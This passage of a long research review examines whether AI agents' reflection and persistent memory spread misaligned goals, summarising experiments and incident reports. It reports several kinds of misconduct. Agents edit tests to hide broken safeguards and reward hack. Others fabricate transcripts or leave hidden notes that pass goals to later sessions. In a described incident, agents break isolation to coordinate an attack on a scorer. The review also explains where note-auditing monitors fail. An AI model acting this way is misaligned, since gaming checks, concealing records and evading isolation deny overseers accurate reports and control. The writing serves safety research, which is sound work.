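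Matt thinks a capable AI might never consider it, because the AI could have learned to combine humanlike research tactics in new ways without searching through everything it knows for the most effective plan. His opponent replies that original research consists of repeatedly noticing what one lacks and finding a way to get it in unfamiliar situations. An AI that has learned to do this in general will also find a way to get a server when it lacks one. The opponent adds that an agent with a fixed research style would notice after six months that it never has certain kinds of ideas, and would work to correct this. A habit that gets in the way of the agent's goal would therefore tend to disappear, while a restraint built into the goal would last longer.

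Matt's best reply is that training can shape which options occur to a model. He imagines a model trained to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and argues that it would just say "blah" without searching for ways to say it. His opponent came to accept this for a single word but not for longer behaviour. They stopped before properly discussing reflection, which the opponent called probably the biggest hurdle for Matt's view.

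In the comments, one reader suggested letting an AI rethink its methods but blocking any rethinking above a certain level. Another replied that the block would have to hold while the AI worked for six months on an impossible problem, even though the block itself was obstructing the solution. The first reader's proposal looks harder to defend as tasks get longer. The objection matters less for short tasks, because an assistant that answers one question and stops has little chance to notice its own habits.

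### How easily models change their minds

In the earliest experiment on the subject, as Herd describes it, Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models of the GPT‑4 era would move sensibly from a subgoal back to its parent goal. They didn't investigate the hardest part of the subject, which is what models conclude about their top-level goal.

Later work has measured how much a model's views change in one session. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and asked the same question again. In one set of tests, two models debated for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries (requests that one model would accept and another refuse). Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied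 a view. The table shows how often the models' answers and actions changed. Its persuasion results come from tests in which the persuader supplied facts.

| Model | View changed in debate | Action changed in debate | View changed by persuasion | Action changed by persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT‑OSS‑120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
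| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

These models are from 2025, and their successors may be steadier. The figures also mix improvement with deterioration, because a model counts as shifting whether it goes from refusing a dangerous request to accepting it or the reverse. According to Geng and colleagues, Claude's frequent refusals of the safety queries made it more likely to convince its opponent that a request was harmful. Some of the shifts may therefore have been corrections, and a rate of 54.7% is compatible with any ratio of *c* to *p*.

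In Claude's row, actions changed more often than stated views, so a reviewer who read only what Claude said about its values would have missed part of the change.

Models also changed their stated views when nobody was trying to persuade them. In a second set of tests, they read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 political questions. Grok 4 changed its answer 27.2% of the time and GPT‑5 did so 13.5% of the time. Stated views moved toward the politics of the text. When models did their own research, they changed their answers less often, between 1.7% and 10.8% of the time.

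Geng and colleagues then removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. This should have weakened the effect if the models had been weighing arguments, but it did not do so consistently. They conclude that the general framing of the text mattered more than specific information in it. This suggests that much of the movement isn't reflection. When framing moves a model, *c*/*p* depends as much on what the model happens to read as on how well it reasons.

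Some apparent changes in a model's values are just noise. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that GPT‑4o and DeepSeek V3, given the subjective task of choosing emojis for posts, answered more than half the questions inconsistently over five identical runs. Choosing emojis is a poor stand-in for ethical judgment, but the result shows why a different answer doesn't always reflect a change in values. In *Model vs. User* (2026), value scores fluctuated from turn to turn even when nobody was steering the model, and a Qwen model's scores fluctuated about twice as much as a small Llama's. Framing can also affect a model's answers. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) compared answers to about 115,000 pairs of prompts that framed opposite sides of a public controversy, and found that models differ widely in whether they keep one stance across a pair. If a model has no steady position on an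 issue, reflection has nothing definite to improve or worsen.

### Reflection without an opponent

When models think for longer, their moral verdicts change much less. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with extended reasoning switched on and off. The models' verdicts agreed about as much either way. Reasoning changed a model's stated ethical framework more often than its verdict. On 21 scenarios where the models disagreed, reasoning brought them somewhat closer together, but this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Reasoning also made three of the five models more consistent in how they judged people from different demographic groups, and made none less consistent. This greater consistency is one of the few changes in these studies that most people would call an improvement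 without first settling a moral argument.

Reflection can also bring a model's actions closer to its own judgement. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two small open models tended to act against what they judged right. Asking them to consider what was at stake before acting moved their choices further toward that judgement than an equally long task with no moral content did. One of the two, OLMo‑3, usually ran out of space before it finished reasoning, but the effect still appeared. This helps if the model's judgement is sound, but reflection also makes a model with mistaken judgement act on its mistake more reliably.

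Trained values seem to limit where short reflection can lead. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons about its answers using written principles. In one test, "harmfulness" replaced "harmlessness" among the principles, and the model answered 500 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Its tone became combative, but a manual check found that it still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. That suggests a low *p* for crude attempts at corruption. The same resistance would lower *c* in a model whose trained values were the problem.

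*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this question. Six models each received an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it. Each model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared itself finished. It also left a message for the next version. In some runs, Stroganov set no goal. In others, he told the model to make itself happier, or to become better in whatever sense it chose. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54, normally with a limit of 20 versions per run.

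The models differed most in whether they could stop revising. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, after about three versions on average. GPT‑4o did so in only one run of nine. Stroganov let one of its other runs continue, and it was still revising at version 101. At version 50 it announced a "remarkable evolution", though it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". Opus rejected 71.6% of its own drafts, while GPT‑4o rejected 3.6%. If changes had to pass review, a model like GPT‑4o would fill the queue with changes that made no real difference.

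Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' prompts and lasted through more than 100 rewrites. This is the best evidence here that a model's stated values can survive repeated self-revision. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, and the models may have behaved differently. Each model also wrote every version with the same weights, so its trained values, and any trained flaws, could have shaped the prompt again at each rewrite.

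A sincere self-diagnosis can be wrong. In one exchange, an instance of Opus was asked what it would change about its prompt and replied that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times and perhaps got too much emphasis. The instance testing it pointed out that the word did not appear at all, and the first instance admitted that it had been confident in a criticism it had made up. The restaurant assistant's account of why it praises bad plans could be invented in the same way, and it would be harder to check, because the testing instance could simply read the prompt, while nobody can read tendencies in the weights so easily.

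Long conversations between models can also lead to states that nobody intended. Herd quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes a "spiritual bliss attractor state". Even in automated tests where the models had specific tasks or roles, about 13% of interactions reached that state within 50 turns. Herd also discusses "Nova", a persona of GPT‑4o that claims to be conscious and to want to survive. Users seem to have triggered it by accident, often by asking the model about itself. He regards such cases as anecdotes, and neither involves a model reasoning carefully about what it ought to want, but they do show that a model's stated aims can change a lot in one session without an attacker.

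### Who could say that a new goal is better

Most of these experiments count changes, and few assess whether a change was for the better. A typical prompt, from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), has the model report, yes or no, whether its judgement changed after a persuasive challenge. Other work examines stability. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that a model's performance stabilises over successive rounds when someone repeatedly instructs it to correct its answers on moral grounds. This stability helps predict what a model will do, but a model can settle on a mistake, and in this experiment the moral direction came from the instructions.

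Stroganov did test for improvement. He took questions from the models' own trials, generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new, and had a judge choose between them without knowing which was which. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. This is a careful way to test whether the edits had any effect, but the judge was always the same model that had written the prompts, running with either the old prompt or none. The test could show at most that a model approves of its successor, which is weak evidence of improvement for the same reason that Claude's agreement with its constitution is weak evidence.

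*The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that reflection improves reliability only when something outside the model verifies the result, such as an experiment, human feedback or a formal proof. Outside verification is possible for some goals. Researchers could train one model to seek approval, leave an otherwise identical model alone, and let both reason about their goals over many sessions. The share of sessions in which the first model adopted a sound replacement goal would estimate *c*, and the share in which the second adopted a worse goal would estimate *p*. If corruptions are rare, this would take many sessions. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million sessions without a single corruption. The results would cover only the kinds of flaw that researchers already know how to plant.

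Such a test works for the restaurant assistant because people agree that it was meant to help, and they can check whether it did without relying on the assistant's own judgment. They could follow a few thousand would-be restaurateurs and see whether those who heard frank criticism lost less money. When an AI rejects a means because it fails to serve an agreed end, people can therefore eventually check whether the AI was right. If it rejects the end itself, and decides that users' interests matter less than those of animals or of other AIs, no follow-up study will show whether it was right, and people would have to judge its argument.

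## What experiments show when agents keep what they learn

Researchers have let agents keep lessons from ordinary work and then checked whether the agents were still safe. Safety usually got worse, but how much worse depends on the model, the form of the memory and how the researchers chose their tests. The lessons are about fixing software, pleasing customers or saving time, and the agents seldom reason about their own purpose. No published experiment seems to have planted a flawed goal in one copy of a model, left another copy unchanged, and let both keep what they concluded about their goals.

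### Lessons from harmless work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on a standard set of real programming problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests it carried out from 0.6% to 20.6%.

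The fall is striking because the strategies came from legitimate software work. But the result comes from one model, and it compares the strategies only with an empty memory. Advice on getting programs to work may have made the agent less cautious, or any long technical text may have had the same effect.

Changing the weights also reduced safety. In one method, a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested were less safe after this kind of self-training, even though the material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps they tracked. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

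Lasting change can occur without the agent storing a lesson. Shao and colleagues used software to search for the best arrangement of steps for a group of coding agents. The winning arrangement, which produced three answers and combined them into one, looked harmless, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This was partly because the final step favoured the most detailed answer, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

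### When feedback rewards a shortcut

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases to test for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way that misses the purpose of the task. The cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and each included a history of actions and the ratings they had earned. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound, because reassurance had earned high ratings before. Seven models gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut look good, so we can infer little from the result about how often such histories would arise in real use.

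In another experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history by serving simulated customers for 100 rounds, answering ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety score was stable until round 60, when the score collapsed. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn high ratings. With only ten queries per check, each changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points, so the exact shape of the collapse is uncertain. Still, the agent had acquired much the same flaw as the approval-seeking restaurant assistant, after release and through text alone, and the earlier checks had given no warning.

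*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways experience can override training. In "self-interested exploration", an agent departs from a trained habit, benefits, and does it again because its own record shows that it worked. In "imitative strategy diffusion", agents copy others they have seen benefit. In both cases, the agents' weights stay fixed and their history goes into their prompts.

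To test the first mechanism, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to use code for calculations, using two standard methods, DPO and GRPO. The agent lost 0.7 points for using code and 0.2 for reasoning without it. The agents solved up to five easy problems, where using code lost points needlessly, and then a hard one. The table shows results on 157 hard problems.

| Model | Used code at the start | Used code after five rounds | Correct at the start | Correct after five rounds |
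|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Five rounds of easy problems left both trained versions less accurate than the original model, though they had started out more accurate. It is less clear whether this is a failure of alignment, because the agents had learned something true about easy problems and misapplied it to hard ones. The sample prompt also lists the reward for a correct answer as 1.2 points, although Han and colleagues set it at 5 for hard problems. Code is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points when the reward is 1.2, but an increase of 10 percentage points is enough when the reward is 5.

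For the second mechanism, eight agents played a game for three rounds, each choosing whether to "collude". If enough of them did, everyone gained, and otherwise the colluders lost. When success required four colluders, the original Qwen model initially colluded 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion increased in later rounds of games that required two or four colluders. In one game, five GRPO-trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. But the sample prompt describes collusion as investing in a shared pool that benefits everyone, so the trained preference these agents gave up had little moral importance.

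Experience didn't always weaken trained behavior. In games that required six or eight colluders, early attempts at collusion failed and agents then colluded less, often hardly at all. Han and colleagues also ran a bargaining game in which each agent had to push a number up or down. Over six rounds, DPO-trained agents rarely abandoned their assigned side, while GPT‑4.1-mini did so increasingly often. So whether lasting experience erodes a trained habit depends a good deal on whether agents benefit from breaking it.

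### Separating memory from everything else

An agent that behaves worse after six months may have changed, or its work may have become harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an Enron employee in the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations such as leaking private information increased for an agent with memory, but they also increased for one without it, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. A rise in violations over time is therefore poor evidence that memory caused it.

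Simulated drift is weaker evidence still, because the rate of decline follows from the assumptions the simulation's author builds in. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) uses simulation and theoretical modelling to explore how groups of agents could degrade over long use. Such work can show how small changes would add up if they occurred, but researchers have to observe real agents to learn whether those changes occur.

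Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of an agent's memory at intervals, gave each copy the same 40 test requests, and compared the answers with those of an agent that had no memory. They tested eight kinds of memory in two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions. Memory that searched widely through old material led to violations in roughly 30% to 50% of tests as it grew. With short-term memory, the rate often stayed at 10% to 20%. The rise in violations mostly persisted when they shuffled the interactions, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

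The failures were mundane. In one, an agent had read that two employees would receive severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and it recorded these in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had selected requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so their rates overstate the danger in ordinary use. A random sample showed the same trend at lower rates. Their measure also counts answers that memory made unsafe but doesn't subtract those it made safe.

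They then tested agents that work directly in a developer's files. Each agent had a note of its own describing an unsafe routine, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless text. In all seven combinations of model and software tested, the agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as the amount of harmless text increased. This makes it more plausible that the volume of text itself explains part of the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found.

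*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each agent that could revise itself with a fixed counterpart that could not. Depending on the test, the self-revising agent could rewrite its standing instructions, its procedures for using memory, or its tools. Three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT‑5.6 Luna) each went through 48 sequences, with five tasks to learn from and five safety tests per sequence. The agents could not make further changes during the safety tests. The self-revising agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none.

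That zero results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started with tests that the unchanging agent passed, then reworded them up to five times, looking for versions that only the self-revising agent would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version they tried. Over 3,435 attempts each, the self-revising agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and their unchanging twins 833 times (24.3%). Even this probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers were looking only for failures by the self-revising agents.

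These totals also show how lasting change can correct many mistakes and still do harm on balance. The self-revising agents passed 242 (29%) of the 833 tests their twins failed, and failed 514 (20%) of the 2,602 tests their twins passed. In the terms of the toy model of reflection, a faulty result was about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as a sound one was to be corrupted. But there were about 3.1 sound results for every faulty one, so that ratio would have had to exceed 3.1 for corrections to outnumber corruptions. The figure of 1.5 is not an estimate for goals, because chance differences between runs account for some of the changes in both directions and the tests concern behaviour on particular tasks.

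Failures were most common when agents revised their tools (55.8% of the selected tests), and less common when they revised their standing instructions (38.8%) or memory procedures (37.1%). One tool had hidden sensitive details by default, but after revision it hid them only on request. An agent could use that tool without reasoning about privacy.

### How a lesson outgrows its occasion

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents write and use their own notes. In one experiment, an agent is doing a minor clean-up, such as deleting an old to-do file, when the user tells it that it needn't keep asking for confirmation. The agent finishes the job and writes a note. In a new session, it receives the note and a simulated task with serious consequences, such as processing disability assessments, where it should check with the user before acting.

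In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests over ten sessions. They were right to change the tests, because the software was correct. They then faced 50 cases in which a correct test failed because a safeguard was broken. They should have left the test alone and reported the problem, but many agents changed the test so that it passed.

| Model | Acted without checking, no memory | Acted without checking, with notes | Hid a broken safeguard, no memory | Hid a broken safeguard, with notes |
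|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 5.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Much of the harm came from the wording of the notes. In the clean-up experiment, 69% to 94% of each Claude model's notes turned a remark about one job into a standing rule. Raw transcripts, which keep the context of the remark, usually did less harm. Sonnet 5 hid 82.3% of the broken safeguards after reading its notes but only 0.8% after reading transcripts of the same sessions. But even sessions with notes that a judge model rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe action 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes. The agents often generalised from notes as they read them, so a reviewer could approve a narrow-looking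 note that still changed their behaviour a lot.

The results for Fable 5 suggest that some models can keep lessons with little loss of safety, but its score on the broken safeguards should be interpreted cautiously because a safety filter ended 39% of its sessions with notes. In the remaining sessions with notes, it hid 8.7% of the defects. Newer models also do not always do better. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the test-repair notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, a bigger increase than for either older model from the same families. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19% overall, but from 22% to 34% among runs that finished within the message limit.

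One of Liang and colleagues' experiments resembles the restaurant conversation. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam, that followed uncritical feedback, and complained that people had reassured them when they needed correction. The agents saved notes about this, and in later sessions they read sound arguments. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of these arguments without memory and in 60% with the notes. It also became less likely to prefer the user's poem when that poem was the better of two. An assistant that saves "point out weaknesses in plans" could likewise stop flattering people with bad plans but also discourage people with good ones. These tests used good work, so they measure the correction's harm but not its benefit.

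Not every tendency spreads through memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) used an automatic judge that favored long answers to select which of an agent's answers went into memory. A second agent, with no such judge, then drew on that memory. Liu measured the distance between its distribution of scores and that of an agent using unbiased memories, where zero means no difference. With an older DeepSeek chat model, the distance averaged 13.18 over three runs. With a newer DeepSeek model and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was zero, although Liu ran Sonnet only once.

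Liu also tried a judge that favoured appeals to authority. In one exploratory run this preference seemed to spread strongly, but 15 controlled runs showed no effect. The work has one author and covers few tasks, and long answers are more an annoyance than a danger. Its negative results are still useful because they show that stored bias doesn't automatically become behaviour.

Having a model summarise the memories cut the spread of the length bias from 13.18 to 2.03, but in the other experiments, condensing a memory often made things worse. What a summary leaves out could explain both results. It easily loses information about length, but it also easily loses the fact that a user was talking about one old file.

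### Two products that users changed

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was soon posting racist and abusive messages, and within about a day Microsoft took it offline instead of restoring an earlier version. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised and wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay but overlooked a weakness that a coordinated group of users exploited. He didn't explain the weakness, so it is unclear from his account how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was repeating. The case shows how quickly hostile users can find what testers missed, but it is weak evidence of how today's models keep what they learn.

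OpenAI's update that made GPT‑4o flatter users is better documented. According to the company, it released the update on 25 April 2025 and realised over the weekend that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt as a stopgap late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday, about three days after the release, it began a 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before release. Automated tests looked good, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users. User feedback had helped both to create the flaw and to get it through the review. This was a training update made by the developer, not an assistant saving its own lessons, and OpenAI could undo it for everyone at once. The same mistake would be harder to find and remove if it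 were spread over millions of private memories.

### When keeping lessons helps

Several remedies reduce the harm without removing the memory. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide each new case independently. It then refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4%, and carried out 13.1%, down from 20.6%. In the 40 cases of reward hacking, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A few sentences of instruction produced these substantial gains, but the agent remained far less safe than it had been without memory.

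Monitoring did better in some settings. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and looks for risks the agent has noticed but not dealt with. In tests with Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 90.0% of failures that came from revised instructions but only 54.8% of those from revised tools, where the fault can lie in the tool without showing in the reasoning.

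Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor works earlier, before the agent answers, by checking whether the people and details in a retrieved memory match those in the request. It caught 97.0% of violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar's office, but the published scores also imply that about half its alarms were false. A false alarm need not do much harm, since the system can answer that one request without memory.

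There is less evidence that memory itself makes an agent safer. Yang and colleagues found that harmless memories can crowd out planted ones. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with broken safeguards, raw transcripts of honest repair work slightly reduced cheating in three models. Opus 4.8 hid 1.0% of the defects after reading transcripts and 5.0% with no memory. Han and colleagues' agents gave up collusion when it failed. Das and colleagues' self-revising agents passed 242 tests that their twins failed, which also suggests a benefit, though some of those differences are due to chance. None of these researchers set out to store good lessons and measure the gain in safety, which partly explains why positive results are scarce.

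Studies of performance are more favourable, but they have their own difficulties. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) counted 383 runs in which using memory helped the agent and 16 in which it did harm. Yet adding memory changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating the run without memory did. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents that could check the evidence behind a saved insight outperformed agents that saw only the insight, and their lead was larger when the evidence changed their plan. This fits the finding that transcripts are usually safer than notes.

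Memory sometimes makes an agent more honest by making it more competent, because an agent that knows how to do a task has less reason to make up the result. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a case in which an agent without memory stopped searching for a tool and invented plausible web links. An agent that remembered earlier successes and failures searched for each part of the task separately and found the tools it needed. One case can't show how common this is.

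### From lessons about tasks to conclusions about goals

The agents in these experiments learned that customers like refunds, that code is expensive or that a test may be out of date. They weren't asking whether pleasing customers was the right aim. An agent that picks up a shortcut from a rating changes its behaviour without reflecting on whether it should. The results therefore don't estimate *p*, the chance that reflection spoils a sound goal, or *c*, the chance that it repairs a flawed one.

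Reflection might even protect against some of these failures. Of the memory instructions Shao and colleagues tried, the most successful was, in effect, to think again before following a memory. But reflection tends to produce general principles, and Liang and colleagues' agents already turned single remarks into rules that were far too broad.

The experiments are most relevant to what happens after an agent has reached a conclusion. They show that a few lines of stored text can override behaviour that training had made almost universal, without any change to the weights. A stored conclusion about goals could change behaviour in the same way. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to prioritise speed on a small job. Between 77% and 99% of each model's notes recorded this as a lasting goal, and with such notes Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe action in 51% to 72% of later high-stakes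 tasks. Judged by behaviour, this is a durable change of goal, though it began with a user's request and not with the agent's own judgement.

Researchers have also planted a bad goal in one agent to see whether a later, well-behaved agent would adopt it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the later agent did so in 71% of runs, and in 11% even without memory tools. Here too, the researchers did not study how the first agent might have come to hold the goal.

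Blocking only an AI's conclusions about its own goals would have prevented few of these failures, because the notes that led to them looked like ordinary working knowledge. To prevent them, a developer would have to restrict what agents remember about refunds, file clean-ups and software tests, which is the information that makes memory useful.

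## Whether frozen weights keep changes out

An AI's conclusions can outlast its session even when its weights are frozen, because people use AI largely to make things they keep, such as code, reports and plans. Defenders of the gap assume that the conclusions end with the session, which is true if nothing from it reaches a later one. In the notation P(reply | *C*, *W*), freezing the weights fixes *W*, but *C* can still change. If an old conclusion appears in a later session's *C*, it can affect the replies again, whether or not the product has a memory feature. If a developer trains the next model on what the old one wrote, or has the old one help build it, the conclusion can also end up in a new *W*.

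### Notes and files

Suppose an operator turns off a coding agent's memory, and halfway through a task the agent decides that approval is the wrong goal. It can still write that view in a code comment or handover document, where the next agent to open the project may read it.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested how well a bad goal survives the end of a session when no outsider plants it in memory. In the first session, a model's system prompt gives it a goal its operator would not endorse, but the model lacks the tool, permission or occasion to act on it. In the second session, the same model has an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task, the first session's notes and the means to act on the goal. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios and ran each one eight times on each of 11 models. In one scenario, a bank's fraud agent reports an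 innocent customer who has moved abroad. In another, an email agent softens a message that the user wanted sent word for word.

A run counted only if the first session saved the goal and the second acted on it. When the first prompt stated the goal outright, this happened in 58% of runs, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures leave out Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked most of the scenarios. When the prompt described only the agent's values and habits, without telling it to pursue the goal or pass it on through memory, the rate was 18%. When the first session had an ordinary prompt, the second never took the harmful action.

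The 18% is more relevant here because those agents had to work out for themselves both what their values called for and that a later session might do what they could not. But at least one of their prompts described an agent that keeps working notes, and their values came from a prompt rather than from doubt about their training.

The researchers then tried two defences on 156 combinations of scenario and model. Having another model audit each note before it entered memory reduced the success rate from 71% to 34%, and removing the memory tools reduced it to 11%.

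The auditor saw only the text of each note, and it was much better at catching blatant goals. Over the full set of scenarios, it cut the rate from 48% to 14% for clearly harmful goals, but only from 68% to 40% for goals that were merely unwanted in context. A note about copying a model's weights to an outside machine is alarming by itself, but a note about how to treat a certain kind of customer can pass for office policy unless the auditor knows the case. Checking who wrote the note doesn't help, because the operator's own agent wrote it. Most conclusions about goals would also be hard to judge without context. For example, "Approval is the wrong target" reads like sensible advice even if the agent will apply it badly.

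Without memory tools, agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of first sessions. Goals still carried over far less often than with memory tools, because software loads official memory automatically, whereas a later agent has to come across a file and open it. The drop varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried goals over in 15 scenarios with memory tools and in none without them, while Gemini 3.6 Flash carried them over in only one fewer scenario without the tools.

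Some notes lasted a long time. For ten pairings of a model with a scenario, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first and the last, letting each add to the memory but not delete from it. In eight of the pairings the memory grew considerably, and in five of those eight the goal was still about as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. In two of the other three, the model read the note during an intervening session, judged it hostile or inconsistent, and flagged it. In the third, the note lost its effect as other notes accumulated. The three goals that failed to last were the most harmful in this part of the study.

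Replacing the model did not reliably stop notes in memory from influencing behavior. In one scenario, GPT‑5.6 Sol acted on a goal from a note in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT‑5 Mini had written it. For half of the pairs tested, changing the model left the note at least as effective as before. If a developer retrains an assistant to remove a flaw, notes left by the old version could therefore bring the flaw back.

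These rates do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched automatically for prompts that would produce the behaviour and set up the opportunity to act. They claim only that a goal can survive in this way. They also cite reports of similar behaviour that nobody set out to produce. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future instances of itself. OpenAI's models wrote unauthorised instructions, including some to conceal mistakes, into the summaries they make when a long task fills the context window. Such a summary normally serves the same task, so it is more like extending one session than linking two, but it shows models using a record meant for facts to influence later behaviour.

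### Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

Agents running at the same time can also share state without any memory feature. This happened during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking problems and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through internal software they all used. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

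The board worked as a memory that nobody had authorised. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using it. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent happened to arrive with the same task as the board's founder. The founder handed over its research, and the newcomer then directed much of the group's work. OpenAI launched more batches of agents over the next few days, and many of those agents also found the board. Each started with no knowledge of what the others had done and learned about it by reading the board.

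It is much less clear that goals spread. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents unsolvable problems, so they already shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The board gave them methods, a division of labour and company, but they would have wanted to pass without it. A commenter on an investigator's post for the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks and found communication useful.

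This reading fits some agents less well. They risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs on purpose, to gather information for what they called the collective. An agent that gives up its own score for the group seems to have adopted a new aim. But some of the agents that took these risks believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Nobody has tested whether an agent with a solvable problem, or one with no wish to cheat, would adopt the group's aims from reading the board.

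METR's evidence also has gaps. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Most of the activity came from a single internal model that OpenAI regards as unusually persistent, and only about 5% came from GPT‑5.6 Sol. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some of the record of what they did. Those were small tests, but an agent may be able to alter the transcripts that people rely on to learn what it concluded.

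Greenblatt adds that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May. The investigators did not examine that period. If that account is right, the consequences could be more lasting than those of the July attack. Training rewards whatever earns a high score, so habits that agents picked up from one another's messages could have entered the weights before anyone froze them.

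### Prompts that people carry

Users can carry a conclusion from one chat to another by copying text. The man with the restaurant plan might like the assistant's new frankness, save the message in which it explained itself, and paste it into his next chat. He might also post it for other people to try.

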